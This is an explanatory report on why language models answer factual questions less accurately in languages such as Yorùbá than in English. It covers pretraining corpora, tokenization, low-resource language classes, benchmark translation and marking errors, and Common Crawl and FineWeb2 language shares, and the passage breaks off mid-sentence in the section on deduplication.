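# Undisclosed training data and scarce text as causes of uneven knowledge across languages in AI models

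## What multilingual knowledge gaps are and how training data can cause them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer factual questions better in some languages than in others. For *NaijaFacts*, a set of test questions about Nigeria, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 national health survey. All eight gave the right answer, 15 to 49 years, in English, but only four did in Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's largest languages. The answer is two numbers that look the same in both languages, so the other four models are very unlikely to have failed because they lacked the words to answer.

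A multilingual knowledge gap is the difference in how often a model answers the same or comparable factual questions correctly in two languages. One question is not enough to show a gap, so researchers ask many and subtract the accuracy in one language from the accuracy in the other. Such gaps persist in current models. Little text exists online in most languages, and most developers do not disclose how much text in each language they trained on. Both facts are relevant to these gaps, but neither is enough to explain why four models missed the Yorùbá question.

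### What a model learns from

A model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect an immense amount of material from across the internet, clean it, and train the model on it for weeks or months (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For a language model, this material is a body of text called the pretraining corpus. The training software has the model predict the next piece of text, compares the prediction with what actually follows, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. If many texts in the corpus mention that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, the model gets better at continuing sentences about that capital, and its knowledge of the fact is little more than that ability.

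Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, and its language mix is the share of training tokens in each language. Suppose a corpus has ten trillion tokens, of which half are English and 0.001% are Yorùbá. The model would get 100 million tokens of Yorùbá, equivalent to hundreds of novels, and 50,000 times as much English.

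### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text, however many people speak it. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) compare two unnamed national languages. The first has about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the second has 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

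They then sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much plain text and labelled data each had. They measured plain text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, meaning text or speech that people have annotated for some task, by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

| Class | Nickname | What the languages have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
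| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually no text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo, Greenlandic |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans |
| 4 | Underdogs | a large amount of text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch |
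| 5 | Winners | a dominant web presence and heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, is in the same class as Navajo and Greenlandic. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares Yorùbá with Luxembourgish, which has roughly 400,000 speakers. Yorùbá has at least fifty times as many speakers but fewer Wikipedia articles and less text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

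The classes are only a rough guide. They count each dataset as one unit regardless of size, and they count Wikipedia pages without considering length or quality. Some placements also look odd. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which reprints the counts, gives Slovene as an example of class 0, although Slovene is an official language of the European Union and has a fair amount of text. For pretraining, the amount of plain text matters more than the number of labelled datasets, because models learn by predicting unannotated text.

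### Three failures that look alike in a score

A test score shows that a model answered incorrectly, but not why. The model may have misunderstood a word or the grammar of the question. It may never have learned the fact in any language. Or it may have learned the fact in another language, usually English, but be unable to retrieve it when asked in Yorùbá.

Retrieval failures, in which a language model has stored a fact but cannot produce it when asked, can occur even within a single language. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish these failures from cases where the model never stored the fact. To test for storage, they give the model the passage a fact comes from, cut off just before the fact, and either let it continue the text or ask it the question directly. They count the fact as encoded if the model supplies it in more than half of the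 answers they can grade. They count it as known only if the model also passes on four questions without the passage, which vary the wording and ask about the fact from both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played here).

Translating a question changes its wording more than rephrasing it in the same language does. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that the internal steps a model uses to look up a fact for an English prompt sometimes activate too weakly for a prompt in another language, which can lead to a wrong answer. Models don't always do better in English, or worse in every other language. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives the example of a question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly in Hindi but often gets wrong in Hebrew.

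Two follow-up tests help tell the failures apart. One repeats the question in English. The other keeps the question in Yorùbá but adds a Yorùbá passage that contains the answer, so the model only has to read. If only one failure is present at a time, and the English training data contained the fact, the results should be as follows.

| Why the model failed in Yorùbá | Same question in English | Yorùbá question with the passage supplied |
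|---|---|---|
| It cannot read the question | right | wrong |
| It never learned the fact | wrong | right |
| It learned the fact in English and cannot retrieve it in Yorùbá | right | right |

Under this scheme, the four failures on the Nigerian survey question in Yorùbá come from reading or retrieval rather than missing knowledge, because all eight models answered the question correctly in English. The English result doesn't show which of the two is responsible. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) studies how well models understand evidence in different languages.

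Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test built from exam questions in 91 languages, use the first. They ask each question in its original language and in English, then record whether the model is right in both, only in English, only in the original, or in neither. To separate reading from retrieval, they use as a control questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as some in mathematics or physics. If switching from English to another language lowers a model's accuracy as much on these questions as on questions about a particular place, the model probably has trouble with the language in general rather than with access to local facts. They also describe an error that fits none of the three kinds well. When asked for the voting age or the speed limit, a model may understand the question and know the local rule but still give the American one by default.

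### From a written fact to a test score

A gap can arise at any of eight steps. Somebody writes a text, and a developer collects it, filters it, samples it and splits it into tokens. The model then learns from it, what the model learned may or may not transfer to other languages, and a test measures the result.

A model cannot learn from Yorùbá text that nobody wrote. Collection also misses some of what has been written, so a fact can be public for years and barely enter a corpus. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models have poor knowledge of Nigerian statistics because the figures are in tables in PDF reports, whereas corpora consist mostly of running prose.

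Developers next filter the pages, using software that estimates each page's language and removes duplicates, harmful material and apparent junk. A filter that works well on English can discard good Yorùbá, and a language detector trained on little Yorùbá can mislabel text in other languages as Yorùbá. The developer then sets the language mix through sampling, either repeating scarce Yorùbá text several times to raise its share or leaving the share as the web supplies it. Two developers who start from the same pages can therefore end up with very different corpora.

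A rarer language's share of the training tokens overstates its share of the content. Computers store text as bytes, and Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character. Yorùbá uses the Latin alphabet, but its dotted ọ also takes three bytes. Because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, languages are compared by their byte premium, which is how many more bytes one language needs than another to write the same content. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, widen the difference. They build their vocabulary by merging byte sequences that recur often, so common English words become single tokens while words in a rarer language break into fragments. A million tokens of such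 a language therefore hold less content than a million tokens of English.

Each occurrence of a fact in the training text is an exposure. When a fact has few or no exposures in Yorùbá, a model answering in Yorùbá must rely on cross-lingual transfer, which is the use in one language of what a model learned from text in another. Some transfer is always necessary because no corpus can repeat every fact in every language, yet developers seldom train for it directly. Philippy and colleagues call it a by-product of training one set of parameters on many languages at once, and warn that it is neither uniform nor guaranteed. It depends, among other things, on the make-up of the corpus and how similar the two languages are.

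A test can show a gap between languages that the model doesn't have. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) cites a word problem in which every second glass is discounted. In the German translation, every glass after the first is discounted. A model that solves the German version correctly gets a different answer, which the test marks as wrong. The marking software can also miss a correct answer in an unexpected format.

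A gap may therefore come from scarce text, from choices the developer makes between collecting text and tokenizing it, from weak transfer between languages, or from a faulty test. All of these causes can contribute to the same gap, but they need different remedies. For example, paying people to write and digitise Yorùbá text would not fix a mistranslated test question, and it would help little if a filter then removed the new pages.

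Outsiders can usually count the Yorùbá pages in a public crawl and read the questions in a published test. They usually cannot see which pages a developer collected beyond the public crawls, what the filters removed, or how heavily the developer sampled each language. So they use a measurable proxy, such as a language's share of Common Crawl, in place of its unknown share of the training corpus.

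### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of the hidden part outsiders can see depends on what the developer releases. A closed model takes in text through a website or a programming interface and returns text. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, stress that the procedure in between is unknown and may involve more than a language model, for example hidden instructions, filters or web search. This is a serious problem for factual tests, because if the product looks up the Nigerian survey online, its correct answer is no evidence about the training data.

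An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Michaelov and colleagues also expect it to come with the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and the code to run the model. A researcher can then keep one version fixed and offline, count how many tokens a Yorùbá sentence takes, and see the probability the model gives to each possible answer. The researcher still can't inspect the training corpus, because the download doesn't list the texts and each of the billions of parameters is the sum of a great many small adjustments those texts caused. People often call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most come without their training data or training code. It lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, similarly distinguishes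 models that come with weights alone from models that outsiders could substantially reproduce.

A fully open model comes with its parameters, its training data and the code to rebuild it. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are among the best known. With such a model, a researcher can search the training data for a fact, count how often it appears in each language, and compare the counts with the model's answers. But the models most people use are not fully open. *Instella* (2025), the technical report on a small fully open model, states that earlier fully open models of similar size performed considerably worse than the best open-weight ones, so findings from them may not apply to stronger systems.

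The training data of N-ATLaS, one of the eight models that Afolabi and colleagues tested, is only partly disclosed. Its Nigerian developers built it by adapting Meta's Llama 3 to Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Anyone can download the model, and its documentation reports roughly 200,000 training examples for each of the three languages. But those examples were used for the adaptation, after pretraining. Neither that figure nor the downloaded parameters show how much Yorùbá was in Llama 3's pretraining corpus, the source of most of that model's knowledge.

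## How large the gaps are in current models

People outside Meta can't measure how much Yorùbá text is in Llama 3's pretraining corpus, but they can test how accurately a model answers questions in Yorùbá. On many tests, the strongest recent models score only a few points lower in other widely spoken languages than in English, but considerably lower in languages such as Yorùbá. The gaps are usually larger for smaller models. They also depend heavily on the test, and in one well-known case errors in the questions and the marking caused most of the gap.

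### How the main tests work

Global MMLU is a version of MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, offered in 42 languages through a mix of human and machine translation. Every language gets the same questions, so if the translations are sound, the difference between a model's scores in two languages directly measures the gap. Romanou and colleagues class the content as US-centric, which is a weakness because a model could do well on the Yorùbá version and still know little about Nigeria.

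MultiLoKo contains questions about local matters written separately in each of 31 languages, along with translations of those questions. INCLUDE gathers questions from real exams in 44 languages. Its successor, INCLUDE-2.0, has more than 220,000 questions from exams ranging from school papers to driving tests, and about 78% of them had not been public before. These tests can show whether a model knows what people in a place are expected to know. Their scores can't be compared directly between languages, because the Turkish and Oromo questions, for example, come from different exams on different subjects.

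Regional tests cover a single language or a group of neighbouring ones. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for AI (HAI), lists 26 of them, including one for 64 African languages and one drawn from Polish national exams. They are useful for choosing a model for a language such as Polish, but most have no English version for comparison. A few other tests, such as ECLeKTic, are designed to detect cross-lingual transfer.

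### Scores of 2026 models

For twenty of the 91 languages in INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues report the highest score that any tested model achieved in each language. The table shows twelve of these languages. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Language | Country | Questions | Best model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Turkey | 2,765 | GPT-5.5 | 94.8% |
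| Gujarati | India | 321 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.2% |
| Dutch | Netherlands, Belgium | 1,446 | GPT-5.5 | 90.5% |
| Nepali | Nepal | 1,316 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.5% |
| Indonesian | Indonesia | 11,045 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.2% |
| Hebrew | Israel | 2,282 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% |
| Dagbani | Ghana | 1,160 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0% |
| Idoma | Nigeria | 642 | GPT-5.5 | 47.0% |
| Ewe | Ghana | 350 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% |
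| Tangale | Nigeria | 273 | Mistral 7B | 34.1% |
| Galician | Spain | 350 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31.7% |
| Oromo | Ethiopia | 993 | Gemma 3 4B | 27.0% |

The Turkish and Oromo exams differ, so the 68-point gap between their scores doesn't measure knowledge alone. Some of the low scores also look suspicious. Oromo has tens of millions of speakers, yet the highest-scoring model in Oromo is a small one that barely beats guessing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scores 23.3%. Either all the models are guessing or something is wrong with the questions or the answer key. Scarce text is also a poor explanation for the 31.7% score in Galician, because Galician is so close to Portuguese that a model good at Portuguese should be able to read it.

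A fairer comparison is between the original questions and their English versions, which GPT-5.5 produced. Averaged over all the languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 79.7% right in the original languages and 71.2% in English. The three other commercial models in the study (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7) also did better in the original languages. Most open-weight models did better in English. Among these, Llama 3.1 8B had the widest difference, with 47.0% right in English and 34.7% in the original languages.

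Errors in the English versions may partly explain the commercial models' reversed gap, since nobody checked all the machine translations. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points lower in English even on the control questions, which have the same answer everywhere, and 9.7 points lower on questions tied to a place. The difference of about 4 points could reflect facts that the model recalls better in the local language. For the other three models, this difference is roughly 4 to 5 points.

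On most translated tests from 2026, models still score higher in English than in other languages. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to 14 models in English and eight other languages, and average accuracy was highest in English. Across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged between 79.0% and 84.0%, while no other model averaged above 60.0%. Qwen3-32B, the best non-proprietary model overall, scored 21.7 points lower in these three languages than in six better-resourced ones. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematics, and 86.5 and 86.1 on science.

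Models no longer always score higher in English than in Indian languages on tests of factual knowledge. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) reports scores for Gemma 4 31B that range from 56.9% to 66.9% across ten languages, with English at 62.2%. In the first version of the test, every model scored higher in English than in any of the Indian languages.

Gaps also appear in languages with plenty of text. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. On one of its measures, Kimi 2.6 scores 51.7 in English but 36.9 in Spanish. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on simple questions about short scenarios in 12 languages. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 82% in English, but only 59% in Japanese, which Joshi and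 colleagues classify as one of the seven best-resourced languages.

Some developers now publish their own comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card*, released with the model in February 2026, was the company's first to assess the gap between English and several low-resource languages. Another Anthropic card uses Global MMLU and MILU, a test of Indian languages.

Older figures suggest that the gaps have narrowed as models improved. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page from 2025, lists the scores of five Claude models on a professionally translated version of MMLU. The weakest model scored 80.1% in Hindi and 46.1% in Yorùbá, a difference of 34 points. The strongest scored 96.7% and 78.9%, a difference of about 18 points.

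### Arabic and a Slovenian dialect

Stanford HAI argues that global tests understate the language gap. One of its examples is HELM Arabic, which combines seven Arabic tests. LLM-X, from the regional company Arabic.ai, came first with an average of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.81 for GPT-5.1. Arabic.ai helped develop HELM Arabic, so its win calls for some caution. The ranking also doesn't measure how much worse each model does in Arabic than in English. Regional models don't always win. On *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, the Indian model Sarvam 30B trails Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B by 17 to 28 points in the Indian languages.

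A Slovenian test of common sense exists in both the standard language and the dialect of Cerkno, a town in western Slovenia. GPT-5 scored 99.8% in standard Slovenian and 88.6% in the dialect. Llama 3.3 fell from 87.0% to 53.6%, and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell from 90.0% to 53.2%. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and these two models did little better than chance in the dialect. Because the questions need little factual knowledge, the models probably had trouble reading the dialect, which rarely appears in training data.

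### Errors in a mathematics test

MGSM is a standard multilingual test made up of 250 English school mathematics problems, which professional translators put into ten languages in 2022. *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, by a team at Google, reports MGSM results for 11 models, all of which did worse in the other languages than in English. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. French has far more text than Swahili, so scarcity could not explain the lower French score.

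The team found two main sources of error: mistranslated problems and the small program that extracts the final number from a model's reply. In one problem, the German translation changed the question from how many girls are not in the girl scouts to how many are. In another, it changed the price of an orange from 5 less than a watermelon to 5 times less. The program treated a dot as a decimal point, but French often uses a dot to separate thousands, so a correct answer of 2.000 became 2. The program also failed on Bengali digits, which is the main reason Gemma 3 27B scored only 45.2% in Bengali.

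To repair the questions, the team looked for translated ones that most of the strong models answered incorrectly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again, used Gemini to check that no relevant fact had changed, and tested whether models could now solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the original. They also edited 22 of the English problems, some of which were ambiguous, and wrote a more tolerant program for reading the answers.

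GPT-5's French score rose 10 points with the new program and another 8.4 with the corrected questions. The gap between its French and English scores shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems out of 250. Gemma 3 27B rose to 91.2% in Bengali. After the corrections, no two languages differed by more than 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the three scored highest in English.

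The repair method is biased towards finding no gap. If strong models fail a problem in Telugu because their Telugu is weak, the procedure keeps revising that problem until they pass. The team acknowledges that its edits may have changed the difficulty of some problems. But the improvement from reading numbers correctly does not depend on these revisions, and for French it accounted for more than half of GPT-5's original gap.

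### How mistranslation produces a gap

Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions in both English and Yorùbá. It is given a test of 1,000 questions in each language, but the translators have distorted 100 of the Yorùbá questions so that the official answers no longer fit. The model gets 810 of the 900 sound questions right and none of the other 100, because its answers don't match the key. It scores 81% in Yorùbá, so there appears to be a gap of 9 points when there is no real gap.

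If the questions are multiple choice with four options, the model might hit the official answer on about 25 of the distorted questions by luck. The apparent gap is then 6.5 points. In general:

apparent gap = share of distorted questions × (accuracy on sound questions − accuracy on distorted ones)

A weaker model that answers only half of the error-free questions correctly would lose 5 points to the same errors if the answers are open-ended. Bad translations therefore lower strong models' scores more, and as models improve, the errors account for a growing share of the remaining gap. GPT-5's 8.4 points in French correspond to 21 problems.

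### Why mathematics is a poor guide to facts

A school mathematics problem, like those in MGSM, contains everything needed to solve it. A model that can parse the Swahili text can use arithmetic learned from English, and the answer is a number. A question about a Nigerian health survey can't be answered from its wording alone. The figure must have been in the model's training data, and the model must be able to retrieve it in the language of the question. Closing the gap on MGSM therefore shows that models can parse a language and apply a general skill in it, but not that they can retrieve the same facts in it as in English.

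MGSM is also too easy for the best models, which leaves little room for differences between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* warns that harder tests might still reveal large gaps, and *XLGoBench* (2026) supports this. It tests models on algorithmic tasks at several levels of complexity. It finds no gaps at the low levels but significant gaps overall, with the largest in Tamil and Telugu.

### Knowledge that a question fails to draw out

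A low score can also depend on how the tester asks. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six families of open-weight models on grammar in 101 languages. It used pairs of sentences that differ in a single ending, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". The first method compared the probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences. The second asked the model which sentence is correct and allowed only "1" or "2" as a reply. The inarticulate gap is the accuracy of the first method minus the accuracy of the second, for models that have been further trained to be chat assistants.

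Llama 3 8B scored 57.3% when asked directly and 79.2% with the other method, where guessing gives 50%. Someone who only asked directly would conclude that the model knew almost no grammar. But Gemma 4 31B did better when asked directly, scoring 82.3% against 76.1%, so direct questions don't always produce lower scores.

Low-resource languages still score much lower with the probability method. Chen and Jumelet grouped languages by their number of tokens in Common Crawl. With this method, the chat versions averaged 94.5% in the seven languages with the most text and 62.5% in the 36 with the least, where there was little hidden knowledge to find. A short introduction in the language itself helped more in those 36 languages. The later training also lowered the probability scores in all six families, most of all in low-resource languages.

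The study tests only the agreement of verbs and participles with their subjects, so it does not measure gaps in factual knowledge. It does give a reason to distrust factual tests that require answers in a fixed format. Romanou and colleagues, who required models to answer with a letter between two tags, acknowledge that their scores may reflect both knowledge and the ability to follow formatting instructions.

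### Measuring disparity across many tests

Raw averages are also misleading when languages appear in different tests. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, propose treating each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the language + effect of the test + effect of the model + error

Fitting this to a large set of results estimates what a typical model would score on a typical test in each language. They tried it on 1,364 published scores from 13 older models and variants. Haitian Creole had ranked among the ten best-served languages by raw average, but only because it appeared in a single, easy test. After the adjustment, it ranked 34th.

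They also divide each model's actual score by the score the formula predicts for that language and test. How much this ratio varies across languages measures how evenly a model performs. GPT-4 was better on average than the much older mBERT, but less even by this measure.

The ratio is a poor measure of the size of a gap because the predicted score comes from the models themselves, which hides any disadvantage that all models share. If typical models score 80% in English and 40% in Yorùbá on some test, a model that scores 88% and 44% has a ratio of 1.1 in both languages and counts as perfectly even, though its gap is 44 points. The method is good for comparing models with each other, or for ranking languages that different tests cover.

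### What remains after corrections

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* corrected translation and marking errors in MGSM. The table compares each model's score in English with its score in its worst other language, before and after those corrections, to show where a gap remains.

| Model | Largest gap before | Largest gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 (French) | 0.8 (Bengali, French) |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 (French) | 1.2 (French, Swahili) |
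| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 (French) | 1.6 (Thai) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.4 (Telugu) | 5.6 (Telugu) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 17.6 (Telugu) | 7.6 (Telugu) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.2 (Bengali) | 8.8 (Bengali) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.4 (Bengali) | 12.0 (Swahili) |
| GPT OSS 20B | 22.0 (Swahili) | 18.4 (Swahili) |

The strongest models have almost no gaps left between languages. In smaller and open-weight models, the largest remaining gaps are in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, while the gap in French has mostly closed.

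These corrections cover only mathematics, but strong models' scores limit how much translation errors can explain in other subjects. In *HealMed*, the best proprietary model averaged 84.0% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, so distorted questions can have lowered a model's score by at most about 16 points in those languages. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 21.7 points, of which at least about 6 are not due to translation errors. The true figure is probably much higher, since even the best model must have got some sound questions wrong.

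Models fail some questions about local facts in English as well as in the original language. Romanou and colleagues counted the questions about a place that their models, taken together, answered no better than by guessing in either language. These made up 13.6% overall, but 34.2% for Ghana, 30.0% for Nigeria and 25.3% for Ethiopia. A comparison between the two languages would show no gap on these questions. However, a wrong answer key would produce the same result, and the Ethiopian figure includes the doubtful Oromo questions.

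## How much web text each language has and how much of it is usable

Scarce text can explain a knowledge gap only in languages that have little text. Most public estimates of how much text each language has start from Common Crawl, which regularly publishes a new sample of the web and supplies the text for many pretraining corpora. The April 2026 release contains 2.19 billion pages (Common Crawl, 2026).

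### Shares of the crawled web

Common Crawl estimates the main language of each page with CLD2, a program that recognises 160 languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, lists languages' shares of the March 2026 crawl beside their numbers of speakers. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations that apply those shares to a crawl of 2.19 billion pages.

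| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages in one crawl | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 900 million | 600 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 131 million | 970 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 25 million | 2,500 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 24 million | 120 |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% | 8 million | 120 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 1.1 million | 13 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 830,000 | 2,200 |
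| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 220,000 | 3 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 66,000 | 5 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001% | 22,000 | 2 |
| Quechua (all varieties) | 7 | 0.001% | 22,000 | 3 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001% | 22,000 | 4 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 2,200 | 6 |

Tagalog has more than 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but about a quarter as many web pages. The mismatch also affects very widely spoken languages. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), German has 1.6% of the world's speakers and 5.7% of Common Crawl's pages, while Arabic has 4.1% of the speakers and 0.7% of the pages.

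A language with a small share of web text can still have a large amount of it. In *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) give the shares of the July 2026 crawl as 40.6% for English, 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. Yet one public Persian corpus, Matina, has 72.9 billion tokens after the removal of duplicates. Mortazavi and colleagues argue that Persian mainly lacks annotated data for particular tasks, and that calling it short of text is misleading. Text is much scarcer in Tigrinya, which has about one page for every 700 in Persian.

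The smallest shares are also the least certain. They are rounded to a single digit, and Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts languages with their own scripts, such as Tigrinya and Khmer. Pages also range in length from one sentence to a whole report, so a language's share of pages can differ from its share of words.

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English, and has asked language communities to help it widen its coverage. But this bias can't account for much of English's lead, because the survey company W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, found English on 49.6% of sites in July 2026.

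The 30 languages in *M-GATE* do not include Hausa or Yorùbá, but *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, reports how much text MADLAD contains in each. MADLAD is a corpus that draws on every Common Crawl snapshot available in August 2022.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Text in MADLAD |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 71 to 106 | 2,400 MB |
| Hausa | 77 | 630 MB |
| Amharic | 57 | 509 MB |
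| Igbo | 31 | 251 MB |
| Yorùbá | 46 | 239 MB |

The Yorùbá text comes to about five bytes per speaker, roughly one short word. The speaker numbers are uncertain, and *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation test for Nigerian languages, puts Hausa at more than 94 million speakers.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia matters more for factual knowledge than its size suggests, because it consists almost entirely of stated facts. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) counted 341 active language editions in June 2025, with more than 65 million articles in total. English had just over 10% of the articles, German had 4.6%, and all 53 African languages together had less than 5%.

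Philippy and colleagues report that Oromo, Sindhi, Sundanese and Igbo, like Yorùbá, have fewer Wikipedia articles than Luxembourgish, although each of the four has 50 to 100 times as many speakers. Most languages have no Wikipedia edition. *In Data or Invisible* (Mbengue, 2026) checked the written languages in a large linguistic atlas against Wikipedia and three public databases of structured facts, and found that most had no coverage in any of them.

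Article counts can also overstate how much usable text a language has. Cebuano, spoken in the Philippines, has one of the largest Wikipedias because a bot wrote most of its articles, many of which are a few formulaic sentences about a place or a species. A model trained on all of them could learn very little about what Cebuano speakers know or care about.

### Why there is so little text

Many people speak one language and write another. Nigeria's official language is English, which its universities and most of its national newspapers use, so a person who speaks Yorùbá all day may write mostly in English. Government statistics, including the health survey in the example from *NaijaFacts*, also appear in English. Burkert and colleagues similarly attribute the small amount of Tagalog web text to the Philippine internet being largely in English. In Iceland, by contrast, schools, courts, newspapers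 and the government all use Icelandic, and a third of a million speakers produce more web pages than 80 million speakers of Tagalog.

Inconsistent spelling can also make text harder to use. Standard English keyboards have no keys for the dotted letters and tone marks of Yorùbá, and many people leave them out. *Ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ́* (hoe) and *oko* (farm) then all become "oko", which a model can distinguish only by context. *NaijaS2ST* notes that modern Igbo writers often omit the accents that mark tone. Kurdish has a larger problem, with two competing standards, two alphabets and no common authority to settle the spelling, so Burkert and colleagues left it out of their test. These differences divide already scarce text among several spellings, and software trained on one may not recognise another.

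Much of what people say and write never reaches a crawler. Radio programmes, sermons and market conversations leave no text. WhatsApp messages and posts in closed groups leave text, but a crawler collects only public pages that it can find through links and that a site allows it to copy. People can therefore write a language constantly on their phones while almost none of it appears on the public web. These causes usually occur together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes.

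News is one of the main places where local facts get written down. *Infini-News* (2026), which processed ten years of Common Crawl's news archive, compares the five languages with the most articles to five low-resource ones. English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each have millions of articles a month, while the low-resource languages have between ten thousand and a million times fewer. In some months the crawler finds only one publisher in such a language, and in others none.

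With so few publishers, one kind of source can make up a large part of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of pages in FineWeb2, a large public corpus, that come from state media. It is 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen, 7.8% for Belarusian and 6.8% for Khmer, compared with 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. Russian and Chinese state media publish many pages, but those languages have far more text from other sources. Māori also has a share of 6.8%, but it comes from public broadcasters rather than government propaganda. In languages with a high share, a model trained on such a corpus would learn many of its facts from a few newsrooms.

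### How a crawl becomes a corpus

A raw crawl is full of menus, advertising, spam and copies. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2* how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2013 and April 2024, into a 20-terabyte corpus of about 5 billion documents. It leaves out English, which has a separate corpus. Other developers may process crawls differently, but FineWeb2 is a useful example of such a pipeline.

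The team first removed pages from blocklisted adult sites and extracted the main text from the rest. They then set aside the roughly 40% of documents that their test classified as English.

The next step was language identification with GlotLID, which uses short sequences of characters and can assign 1,880 language labels, compared with 176 for a widely used older program. A program with no label for a language will either discard its pages or file them under another language. GlotLID also has labels for common kinds of junk, so that junk does not end up in a real language's corpus by default.

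The identifier also gives each page a confidence score between 0 and 1. Earlier corpora applied the same minimum score to every language (0.7 in one, 0.5 in another), which penalises languages that seldom get high scores because they have a close relative. FineWeb2 sets a separate minimum for each language, at one standard deviation below the median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. A median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 give a minimum of 0.85. A median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30 would give 0.20, so FineWeb2 uses 0.3 instead. In the team's experiments, the best minimum for Swahili was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili.

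The third step removed near-duplicates. The software cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes a set of short numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If the pages share a fraction *s* of their runs, the chance of this is:

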